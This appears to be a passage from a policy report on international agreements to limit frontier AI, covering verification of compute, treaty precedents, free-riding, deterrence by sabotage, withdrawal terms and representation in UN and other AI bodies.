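A capable state makes that assumption doubtful. It approves the buildings, vets the employees and has an intelligence service that can study every layer at once. Suppose that in 10% of cases some common cause defeats all three layers, while each layer's overall miss rate stays at 30%. The three layers together would then miss about 11% of violations, four times as many as before. If the common cause operated in 20% of cases, they would miss about 20%, so the second and third layers would add fairly little.

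Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but the sensors, taps and chip features all rely on secure hardware, so progress in breaking one might help with breaking another. The layers are also linked in a way that helps the checkers, because tampering with the equipment takes people, and the more people a government involves, the more likely one of them is to talk. This is a good reason to combine technical checks with whistleblowers rather than rely on three kinds of equipment.

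The real miss rates are unknown because nobody has tried these systems against a state. Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent layers wrongly reported a violation in 5% of inspections, at least one would do so in about 14% of them. Baker and colleagues propose that checkers respond to an alarm by first asking for an explanation, then carrying out a focused investigation.

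### The Joint Verification Experiment and the Biological Weapons Convention

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. The treaty went unratified for years, partly because the Americans doubted they could measure Soviet tests from abroad. The Reagan administration used readings from distant seismometers to accuse Moscow of probable violations. Many seismologists replied that the hard rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

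In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range. The first took place in Nevada on August 17 and the second in Kazakhstan on September 14. The Americans' preferred method used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists used the speed of the crushing to estimate the force of the explosion. Both sides also took seismic readings, which they could compare with the on-site measurements.

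The experiment helped the two governments agree on detailed verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The rules let the testing country use equipment that kept the cables from picking up other information about the weapon. The rivals had found a way to measure one number at two of their most secret sites while keeping most other information there secret.

The experiment was a favorable case because relations were improving quickly, the tests took place at known sites on announced dates, and nobody was trying to hide anything. It is therefore much stronger evidence that inspectors can check declared activity, the first half of Baker and colleagues' task, than that they can find undeclared activity. The United States and China could try something similar by measuring the power use of one declared training run in each country, for a model with no commercial or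 military value. That would test the sensors and give officials practice in hosting a rival's engineers.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspection system. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. By the 1980s the program employed tens of thousands of people.

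In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

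Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why inspections would have been difficult. A weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine plant, so inspectors would have to examine many sites closely. The theory does less to explain why governments signed a treaty they could not check. Part of the reason the United States signed is that President Richard Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, so signing required little more of it. Negotiators eventually drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing biological defense work and companies' secrets.

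The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on employees to report violations. Thousands of them knew about the program, but no senior scientist brought the details to the West until 17 years after the treaty was signed.

### Why a fixed compute limit goes out of date

Training a frontier model still takes a large data center, which inspectors can find, but the ideas that make training more efficient leave almost no physical trace. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this algorithmic progress as better methods or data reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. None of the six layers would reliably detect a better method that a few researchers keep to themselves, and each improvement makes any fixed limit on compute less restrictive.

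California and New York use 10^26 operations to help define which models their AI safety laws cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, states that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to algorithmic progress. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

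Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute these models took, even though they use the company's products every day. Governments should therefore be cautious about inferring a rival's training compute from what its models can do.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

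How long a lower threshold would last depends on the speed of progress, which is disputed. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier estimates were about 3. One commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. At a factor of 3 a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. The same drop would take ten months at a factor of 16 and seven months at 60.

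Smaller training runs need fewer chips. If each chip performs 4×10^14 operations a second, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200, and one of 10^24 needs only about 320, which is too few for most parts of Baker and colleagues' scheme to detect.

In a forum post, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply pointed out that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones, and that the important quantity is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. This correction is reasonable, but it affects when a limit would fail more than whether it would. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning, in which a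 model practices tasks and learns from scores.

An agreement could therefore limit the total compute used to make AI more capable, instead of the size of one training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and cap the share used for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

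Such a cap also needs an agreed line between research that improves capabilities and other work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities research, since wrongly including harmless work does less damage than leaving out work that speeds up AI. American and Chinese officials would find it much harder to agree on this line than on a number of chips, and checking compliance would require each side to see more of what the other's researchers do.

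OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model, even if it was trained with little compute. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. In the figures 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on a broad index of capability (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

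Baker and colleagues do not expect a compute limit to hold back any capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses, before the same capabilities become cheap enough to spread. Such an agreement would need frequent, scheduled revisions of its compute threshold. Lowering the threshold brings more data centers under inspection, so each revision would reopen the argument over how much a rival may see.

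## Keeping countries in an agreement

Inspectors can catch a member that cheats, but they have no authority over a state that never joined. A state may prefer to stay out and free-ride on the others' restraint. No world government can force it to join, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members stay because leaving would make them worse off. Barrett (1994) built two economic models of such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Both suggest that the treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem.

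### Why only three of ten states join

Suppose ten identical states could each hold back a dangerous technology. A state that does so gives up 2.5, and every state, including that one, gains 1. A state acting alone would lose 1.5 overall, so none holds back alone. States that sign an agreement decide together and count the benefit to every member. If three sign, each member's restraint brings the group 3 in total, more than the 2.5 that member gives up, so all three hold back. Two members would gain only 2 in total, so they would not.

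| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | (no outsiders) | 9 |

An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. An agreement among three states is stable. If one left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the leaver would lose its payoff of 0.5. A fourth state would get 1.5 by joining but 3 by staying out. In any larger agreement, each member would gain by leaving. Seven of the ten states therefore free-ride, although all ten would be better off if everyone joined.

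*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the theory to infectious disease. It describes the incentive as a carrot and a stick, because members do more when a state joins and less when one leaves. In the ten-state example, the stick is strong enough to keep states in only when one departure would make the others give up entirely.

*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that full cooperation can fail with only three countries on some problems and succeed with 200 on others. In an example with ten states, if restraint lowered a state's payoff by 9.5, all ten would join because any departure would end the agreement, but each would gain only 0.5 overall. If restraint lowered the payoff by only 1.5, just two would join, although each state would have gained 8.5 if all ten had. Full membership can therefore be a sign that an agreement achieves little. Barrett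 concluded that the difficulty of deterring free-riders limits cooperation more than the difficulty of making members comply.

A penalty for staying out can make joining the better choice. Without one, a state that stays out saves 2.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, for a net gain of 1.5. If the penalty is above 1.5, all ten states join. With a penalty of 2, the last outsider would get 7 by staying out and 7.5 by joining.

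The size of a penalty depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member that refuses to trade with an outsider adds 0.35 to the outsider's penalty. Four members could impose only 1.4, so a fifth state would stay out. Five could impose 1.75, and everyone else would join. The agreement could get stuck at three members or grow to ten, depending on what states expect of one another. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise conclude that linking trade to a shared global problem creates, at best, a coordination game.

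### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. It is the best-known example of a treaty that overcame free-riding, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains how.

The treaty banned members from trading these chemicals, and products containing them, with countries outside it. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Members never had to carry out this threat, which was believable because the ban also served their own interests by stopping production from moving to countries without limits.

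Poorer countries had to reach the same final limits as rich ones, but had more time. From 1990 a fund paid their costs of complying, and rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. Those who make such payments can gain more than they pay. In the ten-state example, suppose that restraint costs one poor state 4 instead of 2.5 and that the penalty for staying out is 2. That state would get 7 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it would stay out. A payment of 1.1 would be enough to make it join. This would cost the other nine states about 0.12 each, and each would gain 1 from the poor state's restraint.

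The protocol also requires its members to review the limits at least every four years. They can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the agreement seven times. These rules let governments start with modest cuts and go further as the science and the substitutes improved.

Barrett acknowledges that ozone was an unusually favorable case. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals that caused it was fairly cheap. The companies that made those chemicals were also the best placed to sell the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them. An AI developer that gives up a more powerful system has no safer one to sell that does the same work, and a government may expect to gain a great deal from being first.

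CFCs are also easy to identify and weigh. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) put it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. This would weaken trade limits. The ozone negotiators also planned to ban goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but dropped the plan because experts found it impracticable. Most products of a forbidden AI system would likewise be made using the system without containing it, and a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a drug or write a program.

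A small country that kept using CFCs did a little extra damage, but a country outside an AI agreement might build the system that everyone else had given up, if it had a large enough data center. However, very few states could do this today, so an AI agreement would need fewer essential members than a climate treaty.

### Chips, shared benefits, trade and reputation

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the closest precedent for using access to technology as an incentive. States that promise not to build nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that 191 states have joined, and that violators can lose this access and face action by the UN Security Council. It suggests AI equivalents, such as revoking the licenses that specially designed chips would need to keep working.

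This would put the most pressure on countries that import all their advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that even the great powers lack a complete domestic supply chain, so they too could lose something. But they also suggest letting a chip run if any one of several major states has signed its license, so that no government could shut down another's chips by itself. That would protect those major states from abuse of the system, but it would also make it harder to punish them through it. As long as outsiders can download capable open models for free, access to models is a weaker incentive than access to chips.

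States could also share the benefits of AI with members of the agreement. Yearly payments like those of the ozone fund, or a reliable supply of computing power, would give members something to lose from the start if they left. They could hardly rely on the winner of an AI race to share the benefits afterward. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar arrangement that the economist William Nordhaus proposed for the climate, in which members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders did not get.

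Broader trade penalties can make even a great power comply. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel that broke the rules of the World Trade Organization. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat worked because the European Union was able to retaliate and the rules allowed it to.

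The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, relied on violators to punish themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to one. Severe trade penalties also hurt the states that impose them, which makes the threat less believable, and a target that considers them unfair may start a trade war. A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders would be narrower and easier to justify than a tariff on everything they export.

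Reputation can encourage countries to comply without any special setup, because a government that breaks its word may find it harder to make deals later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if no one can switch off their chips. But future deals matter little to a state that expects AI to make it dominant.

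### Threatening a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much harsher deterrent. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it controlled the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete, and a government that expected this would not attempt it.

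In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage their AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. They believe MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers and can work without a treaty. To keep it stable, they want governments to state what they would not tolerate, allow inspections and refrain from sabotaging ordinary AI services.

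Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. Suppose a surprise attack had a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, and retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on the attacker. By Tan's formula, attacking would make sense only for a prize worth more than 900 (0.9 × 100 ÷ 0.1), leaving aside the cost of the attack itself. Tan argues that the threat of retaliation would not deter states in an AI race, because the loser could not strike back at a state that already had AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM avoids this problem because rivals would act before the project succeeded.

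Rivals would then have to know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a government could tell which step should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI, a research institute that favors halting frontier development, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this may leave too little time to respond. It also calls the argument circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

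Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, automated research will take months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, since no rival has tested how large an attack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. But the critics are right to worry about gradual change, because AI took on a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026 and a rival could not have identified any one day as the crossing point.

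Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also object, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. If a finished project were worth 10 and sabotage worked 80% of the time, continuing would still be worth 2 on average, before costs, while stopping would be worth nothing. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, which would bring them closer to war. The target might also threaten to retaliate. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, and Wildeford and Delaney think this could make China's threats hard to believe.

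Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not have to stop a determined state. Interference would slow the state's project and raise its costs, and the state would reveal its intentions if it pressed on. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until better verification can take over. They think the race itself creates the risk of conflict, so critics are blaming MAIM for a danger that would exist without it.

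Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that rivals would be tempted to interfere even if no one had named the strategy, but that temptation would not necessarily keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports deterrence with reservations, warns that if projects became resistant to lesser forms of interference, only the threat of open military attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. The strategy therefore works better as a last resort behind an agreement than as a replacement for one. Even then, fear of sabotage could make governments less willing to admit inspectors.

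Some researchers at RAND prefer to make states less afraid of falling behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

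### When limits should end

Most governments eventually want the benefits of advanced AI, whereas few people want CFCs back, so governments will ask how a limit on AI ends before they accept it. Finke examined how eight sets of agreements end, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defenses, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what would count as achieving its purpose. Their provisions for ending mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

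Finke considers a cap on the compute used to train an AI system, signed by China and the members of NATO, and judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria. In order of importance, a condition should:

- reflect whether the danger has really fallen;
- leave governments enough freedom that they will sign and comply;
- make it clear to everyone when the condition has been met;
- resemble something that has worked in earlier treaties.

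These criteria conflict. A fixed end date is clear, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents is also fairly easy to check. However, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and a good record with limited systems would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be the most accurate guide, but experts don't yet agree on how much is enough.

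Finke therefore recommends a cap for a fixed five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Members would have to agree to the conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to studying the ozone problem two years before they agreed on limits in Montreal. Because AI moves faster, Finke wants the limits in place from the start.

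The rule for what happens if members can't agree after five years is the weak point. If the cap lapses unless everyone renews it, the member most eager to build stronger AI can wait for it to expire or demand concessions for staying. If the cap continued until members agreed to end it, the most cautious member would have that power instead, and fewer states might sign.

### Leaving early

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

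Four months' notice looks less safe for the remaining members. The cap limits training runs, so a departing member could already own the chips it needs. If it trained a model for 90 days once the notice period ended, it could have a system above the cap about seven months after giving notice. Finke estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about the same time. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

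The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty shows how such a right works in practice. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to attack and survive retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model of rivals deliberately staying vulnerable. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. President Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a separate nuclear weapons treaty.

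This was close to the case Finke has in mind, since the stated reason was a threat from parties outside the treaty. But each government judges for itself what counts as extraordinary, so Russia could not stop the withdrawal by disagreeing. The notice period only gave it time to respond.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended differently. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in early 2021, days before it would have run out, the two governments agreed to the single extension it allowed, of up to five years. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations. Russia said it would keep to the limits on numbers, but inspections and data exchanges stopped. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a member formally stayed in but ended the checks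 that made its promise believable. Finke's notice period would not cover this unless the agreement treated refusing inspections as withdrawing.

States are more willing to join an agreement that they can easily leave. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an agreement if no outsider caught up, but sees a one-in-four chance that one will. If that happened, the government would lose 40 if it had to stay in the agreement and 5 if it could leave. On average, the agreement is worth 6.25 to the government with a right to leave and −2.5 without one, so it would refuse to join without that right.

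The other members have the same right, though. If the United States and China each had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both would still be members after five years would be about 35%. With a 3% chance each, it would be about 74%. A member that thinks its rival may soon leave has a reason to start preparing to race while the agreement is still in force.

Chips with built-in rules could slow a state's departure from an agreement. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would accept new rules only with the approval of most or all members, so a state that wanted to leave would first have to make or obtain ordinary chips, giving the others time to react. But if one state secretly found a way around the rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted. With chips that only report their activity, every member could leave quickly, so the first to leave would gain a smaller head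 start.

Countries can leave the Montreal Protocol fairly easily, by giving one year's notice after the first four years, but none has. A country that left would have lost trade, and poorer countries would also have lost money, just to keep chemicals that had cheap replacements. An AI agreement could also allow withdrawal while making it unattractive, for example by cutting off chip supplies as soon as a member gave notice and continuing inspections until it had left. Members would accept a long notice period only if they believed the agreement could also hold back the countries outside it.

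## How rival blocs and smaller states are represented

Countries have more reason to accept AI limits that they helped write, but each country added to a negotiation is another that can object. Small forums, such as the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, can decide quickly, and their decisions have influence if their members build the technology. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that G7 leaders discussed AI in France that June over lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. France also involved five other countries, including India and Kenya, but most of the world's governments had nobody there.

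The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. Even a UN treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a powerful state that objects to its terms can stay out.

### How voting rules shift power

Suppose all 193 UN members voted on a rule for frontier AI. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, now has 134 members. The table shows who could pass or block the rule if each group voted together. The last two rows weight votes by each country's share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else).

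| Voting rule | Who could pass the rule | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | The Group of 77 alone | Any 97 states |
| One vote each, two-thirds majority | The Group of 77 alone | Any 65 states |
| Consensus | Only all states together | Any state |
| Votes by computing power, simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Votes by computing power, 90% majority | The United States and China together | The United States or China |

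If every state had an equal vote, developing countries could adopt a rule that the two leading AI powers ignore. Weighting votes by computing power would let those two powers adopt a rule that the other 191 states could not block and would have little reason to regard as fair.

Some international organizations give members unequal votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that draws partly on conversations with language models, describes several. Changing members' shares in the International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough votes to block a change alone. In ITER, a joint fusion-energy project, the European Union has about 45% of the votes, and members such as the United States, China, Russia and India have about 10% each. Many ITER decisions still require unanimity,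 which protects the smaller contributors.

A leading power may also give up some control to make an organization look less like its own. Under the early rules of Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, major decisions needed American support plus 12.5% of the votes from other members. After 60 days that requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without any European support. Weighted voting is easiest to justify when members pay for a shared project and harder to justify for safety rules, because people in a country with no data centers can still be harmed.

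### The UN Scientific Panel on AI

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Panel assesses evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue. Neither can make rules or address military AI.

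More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, taking account of their expertise, discipline, region and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality. The 40 come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, so the United States and China together hold a tenth of the seats. Eight members are from Africa.

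The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, after the United States demanded a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favor and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member's links to state institutions. The United States could have blocked the appointments under a consensus rule, but not under majority voting. Two Americans now serve on the Panel in a personal capacity.

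The Panel published its preliminary report on July 1, warning mainly that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and it said that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It could not say with confidence how AI would affect employment or economy-wide productivity, or how well existing governance measures work.

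The United Nations panel also argued that countries need the capacity to influence AI as well as access to it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. According to the panel, models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A model that passes its tests in California may therefore be less safe in East Africa, where a scam might use a local language and a mobile payment system that the testers had never considered. Smaller states can find dangers that developers miss, which is a practical reason to include them.

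### Why governments do not approve the Panel's text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They help choose its questions, comment on drafts, and meet the scientists at the end to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but because governments decide by consensus, a few delegations can hold up a sentence until others agree to soften it. In 2014, for example, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, though the charts stayed in the longer report, which fewer officials read.

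The IPCC has governments approve its findings, which helps in later negotiations because a government cannot easily dispute a finding it has approved. But each IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The AI Panel produced its preliminary report four months after its first meeting, and no meeting of governments had to approve the text. The UN also has no right to review the Panel's findings.

Governments disagreed about this design. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls that they wanted some government guidance and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed more readily on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

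The Panel could be independent of governments without being impartial. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the report does not include their declarations. Tucker and colleagues also criticize the Panel for presenting a broad consensus without showing where its members disagreed. Dignum is not hostile to the idea of the Panel, having served on the earlier UN advisory body that proposed it.

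The Panel's procedure suits AI better than the IPCC's, because a summary that took six years to approve would describe systems no longer in use. The Panel could address much of the criticism by publishing its members' interests and dissenting views, which would not slow it down much.

### What the blocs asked for in Geneva

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' official summary puts it at more than 3,000 people from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. By either count, the meeting was much broader than any G7 summit, but it produced no binding result. The next meeting is scheduled for May 3 and 4, 2027, in New York, according to the United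 Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

Organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments that cannot test the systems their citizens use may see capacity as necessary for safety.

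The statements differed most clearly on human rights. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described the EU's approach as "grounded in international human rights law." The statement of the Group of 77 (2026), delivered for the bloc and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and did not mention human rights, though it supported human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law. The Group of 77 also wanted governments to stay at the center of the process, with full respect for their sovereignty, whereas the EU emphasized participation by companies, civil society and others.

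EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the Group of 77's statement or in Japan's, but Uruguay, which read out the Group's statement, referred to human rights law in its own. The disagreement was therefore not simply between rich and poor countries. A bloc of 134 countries can usually include only what all its members will accept, so the omission shows that some members objected or did not care enough to insist, not that every member opposes the idea. Joining a bloc gives a small state more influence, but the bloc's statement may leave out some of that state's views.

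The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed human rights among four areas of emerging convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The list records the chairs' impressions, and no government has to act on it.

The blocs agreed much more readily that more countries should have access to AI. The EU called for AI that is "widely accessible", and the Group of 77 proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries obtained knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology. They had not agreed on who would provide these. The Group of 77 asked for technology transfer and voluntary funding, while the EU offered in its statement to share its experience in governing AI but promised no money. The South Centre went further in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), asking for a Global Fund on AI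 and for countries to treat their training data as a sovereign resource.

Human rights could also divide the blocs when they discuss particular technologies. If a government obtained a system that helped its police track political opponents, this might count as successful access by the Group of 77's measure but would be an abuse by the EU's standards. Some developing countries may see human rights conditions as another way for rich countries to decide what poorer ones can have.

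Users can also lose access without having any say. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. A hospital or bank that relied on them could not appeal through its own government. For countries that depend on models another government can shut off, a vote in Geneva is worth much less than a guarantee of service or a model they can run themselves.

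### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier and will host its headquarters. Ten of the founders are African and 12 are Asian (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), and the others include Brazil, Russia and Serbia. The United States and the EU's members are absent. The participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African countries had signed. The ten African signatories make up more than a third of the founders but fewer than a fifth of Africa's states.

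Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO's stated purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries and address AI's risks. It would also match members that need technology with members that can supply it, and help align their rules and technical standards. Like the UN Panel and Dialogue, it covers only civilian AI, so smaller states have no voice on military AI in any of the three bodies.

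Any state may apply to join, and the agreement takes effect once three have ratified it. Decisions are made by a Council of all members, which must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. At least two-thirds of all members must attend, so with 29 members a meeting would need 20, and 14 of those could carry a vote if nobody abstained. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) If all 29 attended and voted, any ten could block a decision, so the African founders could block one together but China could not alone.

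Supporters present WAICO as a voice for poorer countries. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the Global South and that Guterres, who attended the launch, said "every nation needs a seat at the table". The voting rules give this view some support, as does the lack of an alternative, since many of these countries have never had a seat in the smaller forums where rich states discuss AI.

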